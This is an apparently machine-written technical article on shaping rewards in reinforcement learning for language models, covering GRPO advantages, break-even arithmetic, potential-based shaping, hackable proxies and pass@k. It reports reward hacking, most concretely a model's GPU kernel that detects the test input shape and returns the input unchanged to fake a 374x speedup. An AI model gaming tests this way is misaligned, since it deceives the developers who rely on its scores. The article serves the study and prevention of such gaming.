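# Shaping rewards to avoid trivial and over-ambitious solutions in reinforcement learning

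## What trivial and over-ambitious solutions are, and how a reward chooses between them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first stage of learning from text, often to improve skills such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can score a finished answer. If a modest answer gets the same reward as an excellent one, the model can end up producing only modest answers. Rewarding advanced methods regardless of whether they work can lead it to produce elaborate answers that fail. Designers try to avoid both problems through reward shaping, which means adding terms to a task's basic reward to guide what the model learns.

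### One task, four programs

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that decides whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given target. The model receives a reference program, which sorts the list and then searches it, and which takes 2 seconds on the test inputs. The model writes four answers:

- The copy repeats the reference program unchanged.
- The brute-force program compares every number with every other. It is always right and takes 8 seconds.
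- The buggy fast program goes through the list once and keeps a lookup table of the numbers it has already met, so that it can find a number's partner in one step. Unfortunately it enters each number in the table before looking for the partner, and so it can pair a number with itself: with a target of 10 and a list containing a single 5, it reports a match. It takes 0.4 seconds, partly because false matches let it stop early.
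- The correct fast program uses the same table with the two steps in the right order, and takes 0.5 seconds.

Any current model could write the correct fast program, but the task stands in for harder ones. Speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. The last four columns show what each program would earn under four simple rewards.

| Program | Correct | Speedup | Pass/fail | Speedup, any program | Speedup, correct programs only | Pass/fail plus 0.5 for a lookup table |
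|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brute-force | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Buggy fast | no | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct fast | yes | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

The pass/fail reward gives all three correct programs the same score, and the copy is by far the easiest to produce. Rewarding speedup alone ranks the buggy program first. Rewarding speedup only when the program is correct gives the order the designer wanted. The technique bonus of 0.5 also ranks the correct fast program first, but a bonus of 1.5 would give the buggy program more reward than the copy. The bonus needed to make attempts that may fail worthwhile depends on how often they succeed, as the break-even rule describes.

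### Trivial solutions, over-ambitious solutions and reward hacks

The copy is a trivial solution, an output that passes the check but does little or none of the work wanted. A trivial solution may obey every rule. Here, nobody forbade copying, the program is correct on every input, and the pass/fail reward worked as designed. But the copy is useless to someone who already has the reference program.

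An over-ambitious solution is one in which the model attempts something harder than it can reliably do, and so often fails. Which solutions are over-ambitious depends on the model: a lookup table is over-ambitious for a model that gets it right one time in ten, but routine for one that gets it right nine times in ten. Identifying an over-ambitious solution therefore takes the failure rate over many attempts, not a single buggy program.

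Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward or its measurement, without doing the intended task. A program that recognised the test lists and printed stored answers would be a clear case. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacks into two overlapping kinds, those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit bugs and missing constraints in the environment. A designer must change the reward to fix the first kind and the environment to fix the second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward, the quantity the designer cares about.

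The brute-force program is a borderline case of reward hacking. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) treats such programs as a controlled form of reward hacking, because competitive programming problems are meant to have efficient solutions and a reward based on small tests doesn't require one. If the task required only a correct program, the same code would merely be slow. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism, and uses "specification gaming" for the broader practice of satisfying the letter of an objective but missing its purpose. By those definitions, copying the reference under a loosely worded task is closer to specification gaming. An over-ambitious program normally exploits nothing and scores badly, but it becomes a hack if the reward favors advanced-looking code whether or not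 the code works.

### How scores change the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Together, these probabilities determine how likely each complete answer is, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model gets no reward while it writes and a single score at the end.

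Much of the work on code uses an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. For each task the model produces a group of rollouts, each one a complete sampled attempt. A checking program or a second, judging model scores them. The algorithm then computes for each rollout a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

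Every token of a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule and a KL penalty keep the steps small. The clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and the KL penalty penalizes differences between the policy's output probabilities and those of a reference model. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 rollouts per question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often sample far more rollouts per task with GRPO than with older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with other rollouts for the same task.

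If the four programs form one group under the pass/fail reward, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The copy, the brute-force program and the correct fast program each get an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and the buggy fast program gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The update therefore reinforces copying as strongly as solving the problem properly. It discourages the buggy program three times as strongly, including all the lines it shares with the correct one.

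When only correct programs receive the speed reward, the advantages are −0.20 for the copy, −0.67 for brute force, −0.82 for the buggy program and +1.69 for the correct fast one. Without the correctness condition, they become −0.79 for the copy, −1.16 for brute force, +1.23 for the buggy program and +0.72 for the correct fast one, so the buggy program has the largest advantage.

The effect of a reward depends heavily on what else is in the group. A weaker model may rarely write the correct fast program, so a typical group might contain two copies and two buggy attempts. Pass/fail rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the copies advantages of +1 and the attempts −1, so training moves toward copying. Adding the 0.5 technique bonus doesn't change these advantages. The rewards become 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which halves their spread, and dividing by the spread gives +1 and −1 again.

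Once all four rollouts are copies, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task no longer contributes to policy updates. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.) A policy can also get stuck at the other extreme, where every rollout in a group fails and a speed reward has no correct programs to rank. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, regard this difficulty as worst when training is hardest.

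### Verifiers, GPU kernels and KernelBench

A verifier is a program that checks an output. In mathematics, it may compare the final answer with a known one; for code, it is usually a suite of tests; elsewhere, it may be a solver or a proof checker. It checks only what its designer programmed it to check. A test suite runs a program on some inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. In the example above, the buggy program would have passed if no test input caused it to pair a number with itself, and tests with only short lists would not have shown that brute force is slow.

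Rewarding code for speed requires measuring its runtime as well as checking its correctness, and the measurement is noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding of a spurious 1.91-fold speedup between two runs of identical code.

Much of the evidence on these rewards comes from GPU kernels. A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out many simple operations in parallel, and a GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks run on these kernels, so faster ones save money and energy. Kernels are hard to write because the programmer must manage several kinds of memory and specialised hardware units. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, already contains kernels tuned by experts. These are hard to beat, and a model that is supposed to write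 its own kernels can call them instead. One form of this is called lazy optimization.

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, turned this into a benchmark of 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete network architectures. The model receives a PyTorch program and writes a replacement. The benchmark runs both on five random inputs and compares the outputs, then times both over repeated trials. The main score is

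Fast@p = share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p

Fast@0 is therefore the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct, and Fast@1 is the share on which it is both correct and faster than PyTorch. The four programs in the example would have a Fast@0 of 75% and a Fast@1 of 25%. The copy does not count toward Fast@1 because its speedup is exactly 1, though timing noise could easily push its measured speedup above 1.

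In February 2025 the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. In May 2026 Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven newer models against a faster PyTorch setting, with stricter correctness tests, and kept the best of five attempts. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, produced a correct kernel on 98.4% of problems and one that was also faster than PyTorch on 53.0%. A pass/fail reward for correctness would give full reward to every correct kernel that was no faster than PyTorch, though not all of these are trivial, since a serious attempt can also be slow.

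KernelBench has supplied real examples of all three behaviours. Zhang and colleagues removed three of its tasks whose reference programs output zero for every input. On those tasks, a kernel that just fills the output with zeros is always correct, so no additional test could reject it, and a speed reward restricted to correct kernels would give it a high reward.

Evidence about over-ambitious solutions comes from a prompting experiment. Ouyang and colleagues showed models three worked examples of advanced techniques, including tiling, which processes a matrix in blocks that fit into fast memory. The models then tried more aggressive optimizations, but more of their kernels failed to run and Fast@1 fell overall. OpenAI's o1 wrote programs that were 25% longer on average. It applied tiling on 77% of the single-operation matrix multiplication tasks and ran faster on them than before, but was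 still slower than PyTorch. The experiment changed only the prompt and used models from early 2025 or before, so it shows that trying more ambitious optimizations worsened those models' overall results, but not what a training reward would do.

Zhang and colleagues describe a reward hack involving ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard tests drew every input from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed with a reported 374x speedup. Reversing the signs of the test inputs exposes the hack.

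### Why speed and open-ended tasks are harder to reward

A question with one right answer leaves less room for trivial or over-ambitious solutions. For example, the product of 17 and 24 is 408, and a more ambitious derivation either reaches the same number or fails. A model may still guess or reach the answer by bad reasoning, but it cannot pass with a correct but trivial answer.

A request for a fast program has many correct answers, but some are much more valuable than others. Chambon and colleagues report that on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of speed improvements to real software, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote correct changes 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. The gap also appears on small problems, so the scale of real software does not fully explain it. Qwen3-32B solved 70.0% of the problems in a set of programming exercises when correctness was enough,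 but 43.5% when its program also had to be in the best complexity class, meaning that its running time had to grow as slowly as possible with the size of the input. Better methods are worth more on such tasks but also fail more often, so any reward determines how much extra value justifies a higher risk of failure, even if its designer never considered the question.

In open-ended tasks such as essay writing, the score itself is also in doubt. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that the standard for such tasks is usually a spectrum of human preferences, with no single correct output. Yang and colleagues add that people who grade creative work disagree substantially. A designer must therefore reward something measurable that tends to accompany quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a familiar result,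 in which a model writes long explanations because the judging model associates length with quality. The trivial solution in this setting is a bland answer that breaks no stated criterion, which is harder to identify than a copied program.

### The main devices

An added reward term can change which policy scores best unless it takes a special form called potential-based shaping, and Yang and colleagues warn that each added term also gives the policy something new to exploit. A technique bonus adds reward for a method the designer considers advanced, such as the lookup table above. A triviality penalty reduces the reward for an output that copies the reference or otherwise avoids the work. A correctness gate applies the other terms only if the output is correct. The speed curve sets how much reward each further gain in speed adds, whether in proportion, in steps or up to a ceiling. Partial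 credit rewards a failing program for how far it got. Jing and colleagues, for example, give 0.05 to a program that compiles and then crashes, and 0.10 to one that runs to the end but produces the wrong output. Test strictness, meaning the size and variety of the inputs the verifier tries, determines which slow or subtly wrong programs count as correct.

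## Theory: when a bonus or penalty changes what is learned

### The break-even rule

Suppose a policy can attempt a task in a safe way or an ambitious way. The safe way succeeds with probability p_s and then earns r_s. The ambitious way succeeds with probability p_a and then earns r_a. A failed attempt of either sort earns f. The average reward of a safe attempt is

p_s·r_s + (1 − p_s)·f = f + p_s(r_s − f)

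and the ambitious average has the same form. The f in front appears in both, so the ambitious attempt pays when

p_a(r_a − f) > p_s(r_s − f)

Suppose a safe method succeeds 90% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, while an ambitious method succeeds 50% of the time and earns 2. If failure earns 0, their average rewards are 0.9 and 1.0, so the ambitious method is better. If failure earns −1, the averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so the safe method is better. The two methods are equal when failure earns −0.25.

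A harsher penalty for failure therefore makes the policy more cautious. The ambitious method fails five times as often as the safe one, so it loses five times as much to any penalty on average. To be the better choice, it must succeed 45% of the time when f = 0, 60% when f = −1 and 82.5% when f = −10. As the penalty grows, the required success rate approaches the safe method's own 90%, however large the prize. Partial credit for failure lowers the required rate, to 30% if a failed attempt earns 0.5.

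The rule also determines how large a bonus the designer needs. In the earlier example, copying the reference program always passes and earns 1. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for programs that use a lookup table, either for all of them or only for the correct ones.

| Chance that the lookup-table program is correct | Bonus needed if every attempt gets it | Bonus needed if only correct programs get it |
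|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 0.90 | more than 9 |
| 50% | more than 0.50 | more than 1 |
| 90% | more than 0.10 | more than 0.11 |

A correctness gate, which gives the bonus only to programs that work, makes the bonus hard for a weak model to earn. But without the gate, any bonus above 1 gives a program that never works a higher reward than the copy.

The same arithmetic can show how often an agent can fail before an existing reward favors doing nothing. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These values rank the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages +4, which is more than it would earn by staying parked. No sensible owner would prefer that car to a parked one. Driving and staying parked break even at one crash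 in six trips. Knox also reports an analysis of nine published rewards for autonomous driving, seven of which gave more reward for crashing halfway to the destination than for never moving.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats p_a as fixed, when training can raise it. An ambitious method that is the worse choice now might become the better one with more training, but only if the policy keeps sampling it.

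### The bicycle and potential-based shaping

When success is rare, designers often add small rewards for progress toward it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

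*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back again therefore gives a net reward of 1, so the agent can always increase its total reward by making another round trip instead of finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell published the standard remedy in 1999.

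The remedy is to charge for retreat exactly what the designer pays for advance. The designer assigns each state s (the situation the agent is in) a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. Moving from s to a new state s′ then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

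The reason is that the added rewards cancel along any path. With γ = 1, they sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Discounting doesn't prevent the cancellation, because each intermediate potential still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus, at the same discount. If the final state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In Klassen's example, the four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

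Every policy's average reward from a given start therefore falls by the same amount, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. Klassen adds that the most helpful potential would be the best total reward obtainable from each state. With that potential, the agent could see at once whether a step was a mistake. A designer who knew this potential would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

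Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, apply the result to a controller that decides when a language-model agent should retrieve information, check its work, revise or submit. They prove that potential-based shaping lowers every policy's score by the same constant if the potential is 0 at the end. They also prove that a bonus for a particular action can change which policy is best. For instance, a bonus for checking may lead to checks the task doesn't need. They therefore trained their controller only on the quality of the final result.

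### Why the guarantee disappears when a verifier scores the whole output

A code-writing model usually gets a single score for the finished program, so the reward treats the whole program as one step, from the prompt to the end. Potential-based shaping would add the same constant, γΦ(end) − Φ(prompt), to the score of every program written for that prompt. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the constant.

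Any term that rewards one output more than another for the same prompt is therefore not potential-based. Technique bonuses, triviality penalties and speed rewards are all such terms, and each changes the objective. Giving finished programs different potentials according to their methods doesn't avoid this, because the potential must be 0 at the end of the episode.

Designers often need to change the objective. Under a pass/fail reward, copying is already optimal, so shaping that preserved the optimal policies would preserve copying. The 1999 theorem suits tasks whose basic reward is right but rarely earned, whereas a trivial solution usually means that the basic reward has left something out. Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, for example by rewarding speed rather than a technique that tends to produce it. In practice, designers seldom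 make this distinction. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and his collaborators examined in full, none used a recognised safe method of shaping, and only two acknowledged the shaping.

### One-time and repeated bonuses

For agents that work in several steps, the designer must also choose whether to reward a milestone once or every time the agent reaches it. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0.2 for picking up a key. If the bonus is available once, the most the agent can earn without finishing is 0.2. If it is available every time, an agent that picks up and drops the key six times earns 1.2, more than it would for finishing, so it has no reason to finish. As Knox points out, even a constant reward for every step is harmless only when all attempts have the same length, because otherwise the agent can earn more by taking longer.

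A one-time bonus can still change the best policy. If one route reaches the goal 90% of the time without the key, and another reaches it 80% of the time with the key, the 0.2 bonus raises the less reliable route's average reward from 0.8 to 1.0, above the other route's 0.9.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested shaping of this kind by having a language model write the reward functions for small grid worlds. One recurring fault, which they call reward flooding, was that shaping rewards accumulated even though the agent didn't complete the task. Their automatic check flagged a training run when its average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. On a task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time once the language model had revised its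 reward in response to short trial runs. On a simpler task, crossing a gap in lava, the language model's unrevised rewards reduced success from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied widely between runs.

These experiments show how much milestone bonuses can help when success is otherwise almost unreachable, but they are weaker evidence for the revision procedure. When Wang and colleagues used the same detailed instructions for the first draft as for the revisions, none of six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

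When programs are scored as a whole, the nearest equivalent of a repeated bonus is a bonus for each use of a technique. A model can collect it many times by adding useless code. Giving the bonus only once per program prevents this.

### What dividing by the group's spread does

The break-even rule compares average rewards, but GRPO trains on group-relative advantages. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny bonus can have a large effect on training.

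Suppose eight rollouts tie except that one earns an additional bonus b. The average rises by b/8, so the favored rollout lies 7b/8 above it. The standard deviation is b√7/8. Dividing one by the other gives

advantage = (7b/8) / (b√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The bonus b cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 and a bonus of 100 both give the favored rollout an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator matters only when b is close to zero. With 64 rollouts in the group, the favored rollout's advantage would be √63, or about 7.9.

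If the group also contains failures, the size of the bonus matters again. Suppose four correct programs earn 1, four failures earn 0, and one of the correct programs gets an extra 0.01. Its advantage is about 1.01, against about 0.99 for the other three, so the bonus has little effect. A designer may therefore add a small bonus as a tie-breaker, see no effect early in training, and later find that it controls the updates once most rollouts pass. Measurement noise can be amplified in the same way. If a speed reward scores eight identical copies of a program and a timing error makes one appear 1% faster, that copy gets the full advantage of 2.65.

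Groups in which every rollout fails are just as sensitive. If one failed program uses the favored technique and the bonus is not gated on success, the update pushes the model strongly toward that program. A gate removes this push, but then the model learns nothing from the group.

Dividing by the spread also limits how much a rare success can count. A group might contain four safe rollouts that always earn 1 and four ambitious ones that each earn 100 one time in fifty and otherwise nothing. An ambitious rollout then earns 2 on average. In about 92% of such groups, no ambitious rollout succeeds, so the safe rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the ambitious ones −1. When one succeeds, its advantage is only 2.65, and the three ambitious failures get −0.40 each. Averaged over all groups, an ambitious rollout has an advantage of about −0.89. GRPO would therefore train the policy toward safe attempts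 even though the break-even rule favors ambitious ones. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread would avoid this reversal but make updates much larger and more erratic.

The division also affects how much each task contributes. With a pass/fail reward and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the GRPO update as a pull toward reasoning that led to correct answers, with each question weighted by √(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 3 for a question answered correctly 90% of the time and 1/3 for one answered correctly 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors easier questions.

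That conclusion depends on which objective GRPO is compared with. For an easy question, most of the model's reasoning already leads to a correct answer, so the gradient that the weight multiplies is small. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the success rate p, the weighted gradient is √(p(1 − p)), which is the same at p = 10% as at p = 90%. The bias does appear relative to Zhou and colleagues' preferred objective, the logarithm of the success rate, whose gradient is nine times as large at 10% as at 90%.

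### The optimum under a KL penalty

The reference model in a KL penalty is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If π₀(y) is the probability that it gives to output y, R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, training seeks the policy π that maximizes

average of R(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to 1, which introduces a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

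R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The optimum thus keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. For any two outputs a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)]·exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

The optimum depends only on the difference between the rewards for success and failure, so rewards of 1 and 0 have the same optimum as rewards of 0 and −1. Penalizing failure changes the optimum only if it widens the gap between failure and another outcome.

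The formula gives another way to size a bonus. Suppose the reference model writes the copy 90% of the time and the correct fast program 1% of the time. If both earn the same reward, the copy stays 90 times as likely after training. Giving the fast program an extra reward of β·ln 90, which is 0.45 when β is 0.1, makes them equally likely. A bonus of 0.5 makes the fast program 1.6 times as likely as the copy. The required bonus grows only with the logarithm of a method's rarity in the reference model. These figures assume rewards in their original units. GRPO first divides rewards by each group's spread, so the same β can be a weak penalty in one group and a strong one in another.

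Without a KL penalty, the policy's mix of strategies changes even when they all earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of strategies, that GRPO with small enough updates eventually puts all of the policy's probability on one strategy. A strategy that is already common, such as copying, gets sampled and reinforced more often, which makes it more common still, even if solving earns the same reward.

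A KL penalty slows this collapse but may also keep the starting model's flaws in place. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy. If the starting model gives a valid step very little probability, as it does with advanced techniques it seldom uses, the penalty keeps that probability low.

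The formula also assumes a policy that can adjust each output's probability separately. Such a policy would keep the correct fast program and drop the buggy one, so attempting ambitious solutions would carry no risk. In a real model the two programs share most of their text, so training that encourages one tends to encourage the other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how far a limited policy can end up from the ideal, using tiny models that choose each token by looking only at the one before it. Across eight random starting models, between 25% and 42% of outputs were valid before training. Training with a pass/fail reward raised that share almost to 100%, but variety fell nearly to zero. The trained policies ended further from the ideal distribution than other policies the same models could represent. Language models are far more flexible, so the size of the effect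 may not carry over.

### When one reward can stand in for another

A designer who replaces the reward they care about with one they can measure would like some assurance that raising the second never lowers the first. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how rarely such assurance exists. They call a true reward and its stand-in, or proxy, hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If J is a policy's average reward, this means that for some π and π′

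J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The four programs from the sorting-and-searching task show how this can happen. Suppose the true reward is speedup for correct programs only, and the proxy is pass/fail. The two rewards never rank two programs in opposite orders, because pass/fail ties the three correct ones. If each policy wrote the same program every time, the pair of rewards would be unhackable.

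Suppose one policy always copies, and another writes the correct fast program 90% of the time and the buggy one 10% of the time. Copying earns 1 under both rewards. The second policy earns 0.9 under the pass/fail proxy but 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 under the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank the policies in opposite orders, and an update from the second policy to the first would raise the proxy from 0.9 to 1 while cutting the true reward from 3.6 to 1. This conflict arises because the model is not yet reliable, since a policy that always wrote the correct fast program would be optimal under both rewards.

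Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so mixing behaviors in suitable proportions exposes any disagreement. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies, or to almost deterministic ones, doesn't remove this limit.

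For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but a small change in the true rewards can make them hackable. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is now worth more than the other two together.

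The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse. The definition treats a tiny disagreement the same as a disastrous one and includes policies that no training run would find. The proofs also cover only finite environments in which the reward depends only on the current step. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their definition arguably too strict. The result does rule out a proof of safety based on the reward alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or how hard training optimizes the proxy. A KL penalty is one way to limit that optimization.

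### Paying for the best of several attempts

All the rewards so far score each attempt separately. A designer can instead sample k attempts and pay for the best one. With a pass/fail reward the resulting measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When k is 1, this is pass@1, the ordinary success rate.

Rewarding the best of k attempts replaces each success rate in the break-even rule with the corresponding pass@k. In the example with a failure reward of −1, a single attempt averaged 0.8 with the safe method and 0.5 with the ambitious one. With the better of two attempts, the safe method averages 0.98 and the ambitious one 1.25, so the ambitious method is now preferred. As k grows, both methods almost always succeed at least once, and only the size of the reward for success matters.

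*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates the same shift with a policy that aims at a point on a line and lands near it at random. The reward grows with the square of the landing point's distance from 0, up to a distance of 1, and is zero beyond that. As k increases, the best place to aim moves closer to 1, because one landing just short of 1 makes up for several beyond it.

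With a pass/fail reward the effect is different, because an ambitious success earns no more than a safe one. Training on pass@k then mainly moves effort away from tasks that the model already solves. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, argue that rewarding single attempts leads policies to prefer conservative actions and settle into a local optimum. They worked out the advantages for pass@k directly, and *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reproduces the formulas. Applied to groups of eight with k = 4, they give:

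| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Ordinary advantages (correct / incorrect) | Pass@4 advantages (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 / 0 |

When seven of eight rollouts are correct, every set of four contains a success, so the pass@4 score is already at its maximum. Ordinary GRPO would penalize the one failure heavily. Training on pass@4 doesn't, so the policy can keep trying different approaches on such a task, but it also isn't rewarded for becoming more reliable.

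Walder and Karkhanis measured this trade-off on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with two small models from 2024. Training Gemma 2 9B for the best of eight attempts instead of one lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7%, but raised the share of problems it solved within sixteen attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, single-attempt accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.6%, and the share solved within sixteen attempts rose from 56.8% to 61.9%. Walder and Karkhanis report that starting with a large k and reducing it during training can improve both measures.

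Each MATH problem has one right answer, so these results concern the range of problems a model can solve, not whether it will attempt a faster program or a more valuable solution. For graded rewards, the argument for encouraging ambition relies only on the arithmetic and the aiming example. The objective also assumes that someone draws several attempts and can tell which is best. A user who takes the first answer would get a failed attempt more often, because training did not penalize the extra failures.

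## Experiments on bonuses for advanced techniques

The most direct test of a technique bonus restricted to correct answers comes from optimization modeling, the task of turning a practical problem into mathematics that a computer can solve. In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a method they call SIRL to teach this skill to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They are a different team from the one behind pass@k training.

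### Optimization models and the techniques SIRL rewards

In one exercise from NL4OPT, a set of mostly simple problems, a company must deliver at least 200 tires in as few trips as possible. A plane carries 10 tires and costs $1,000 per trip, and a truck carries 6 and costs $700. The budget is $22,000, and plane trips cannot outnumber truck trips. To model this, SIRL's policy defines the unknowns (x plane trips and y truck trips), sets the objective (minimize x + y) and writes each condition as a constraint, such as 10x + 6y ≥ 200. It then writes Python code that passes the model to a solver, a program that finds the best values. The minimum is 26 trips.

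In the simplest kind of model, a linear program, the objective and constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and the variables can take fractional values. SIRL's bonus covers three techniques that go further:

- A binary variable must be 0 or 1, so it can represent a yes-or-no decision.
- A Big-M constraint uses a binary variable b as a switch. If a company may use vans or electric vehicles but not both, the constraints V ≤ 100b and E ≤ 100(1 − b) force one of the two numbers of trips to zero. The 100 is the "big M", a number large enough not to restrict the other.
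- A nonlinear formulation includes terms such as one variable multiplied by another, for instance price times quantity when the company has to choose both.

Some problems need these techniques. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a factory must make 2,000 units on four machines, each with a set-up cost that the factory pays only if it uses the machine. A linear program that ignores the set-up costs gives a total of 35,200 yuan. Adding a binary variable for each machine gives the right answer, 37,000 yuan.

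### The two-stage reward

SIRL's first training stage pays 0.5 for following the required format, 1 for code that runs and 2 for an answer within 0.01 of the known optimum. The second stage adds a bonus of 1 if the answer is right and the model uses one of the three techniques. To detect them, the reward program inspects the LP file, a text file in which the solver lists the model's objective, constraints and variable types. An output in the right format therefore earns:

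| Result | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Code runs, wrong answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right answer, no advanced technique | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Right answer, advanced technique | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Suppose that a plain model and an advanced one both run, and that they give the right answer with probabilities q and p. In the second stage their average rewards are 1.5 + 2q and 1.5 + 3p. By the break-even rule, the advanced model pays when 3p > 2q, or

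p > (2/3)q

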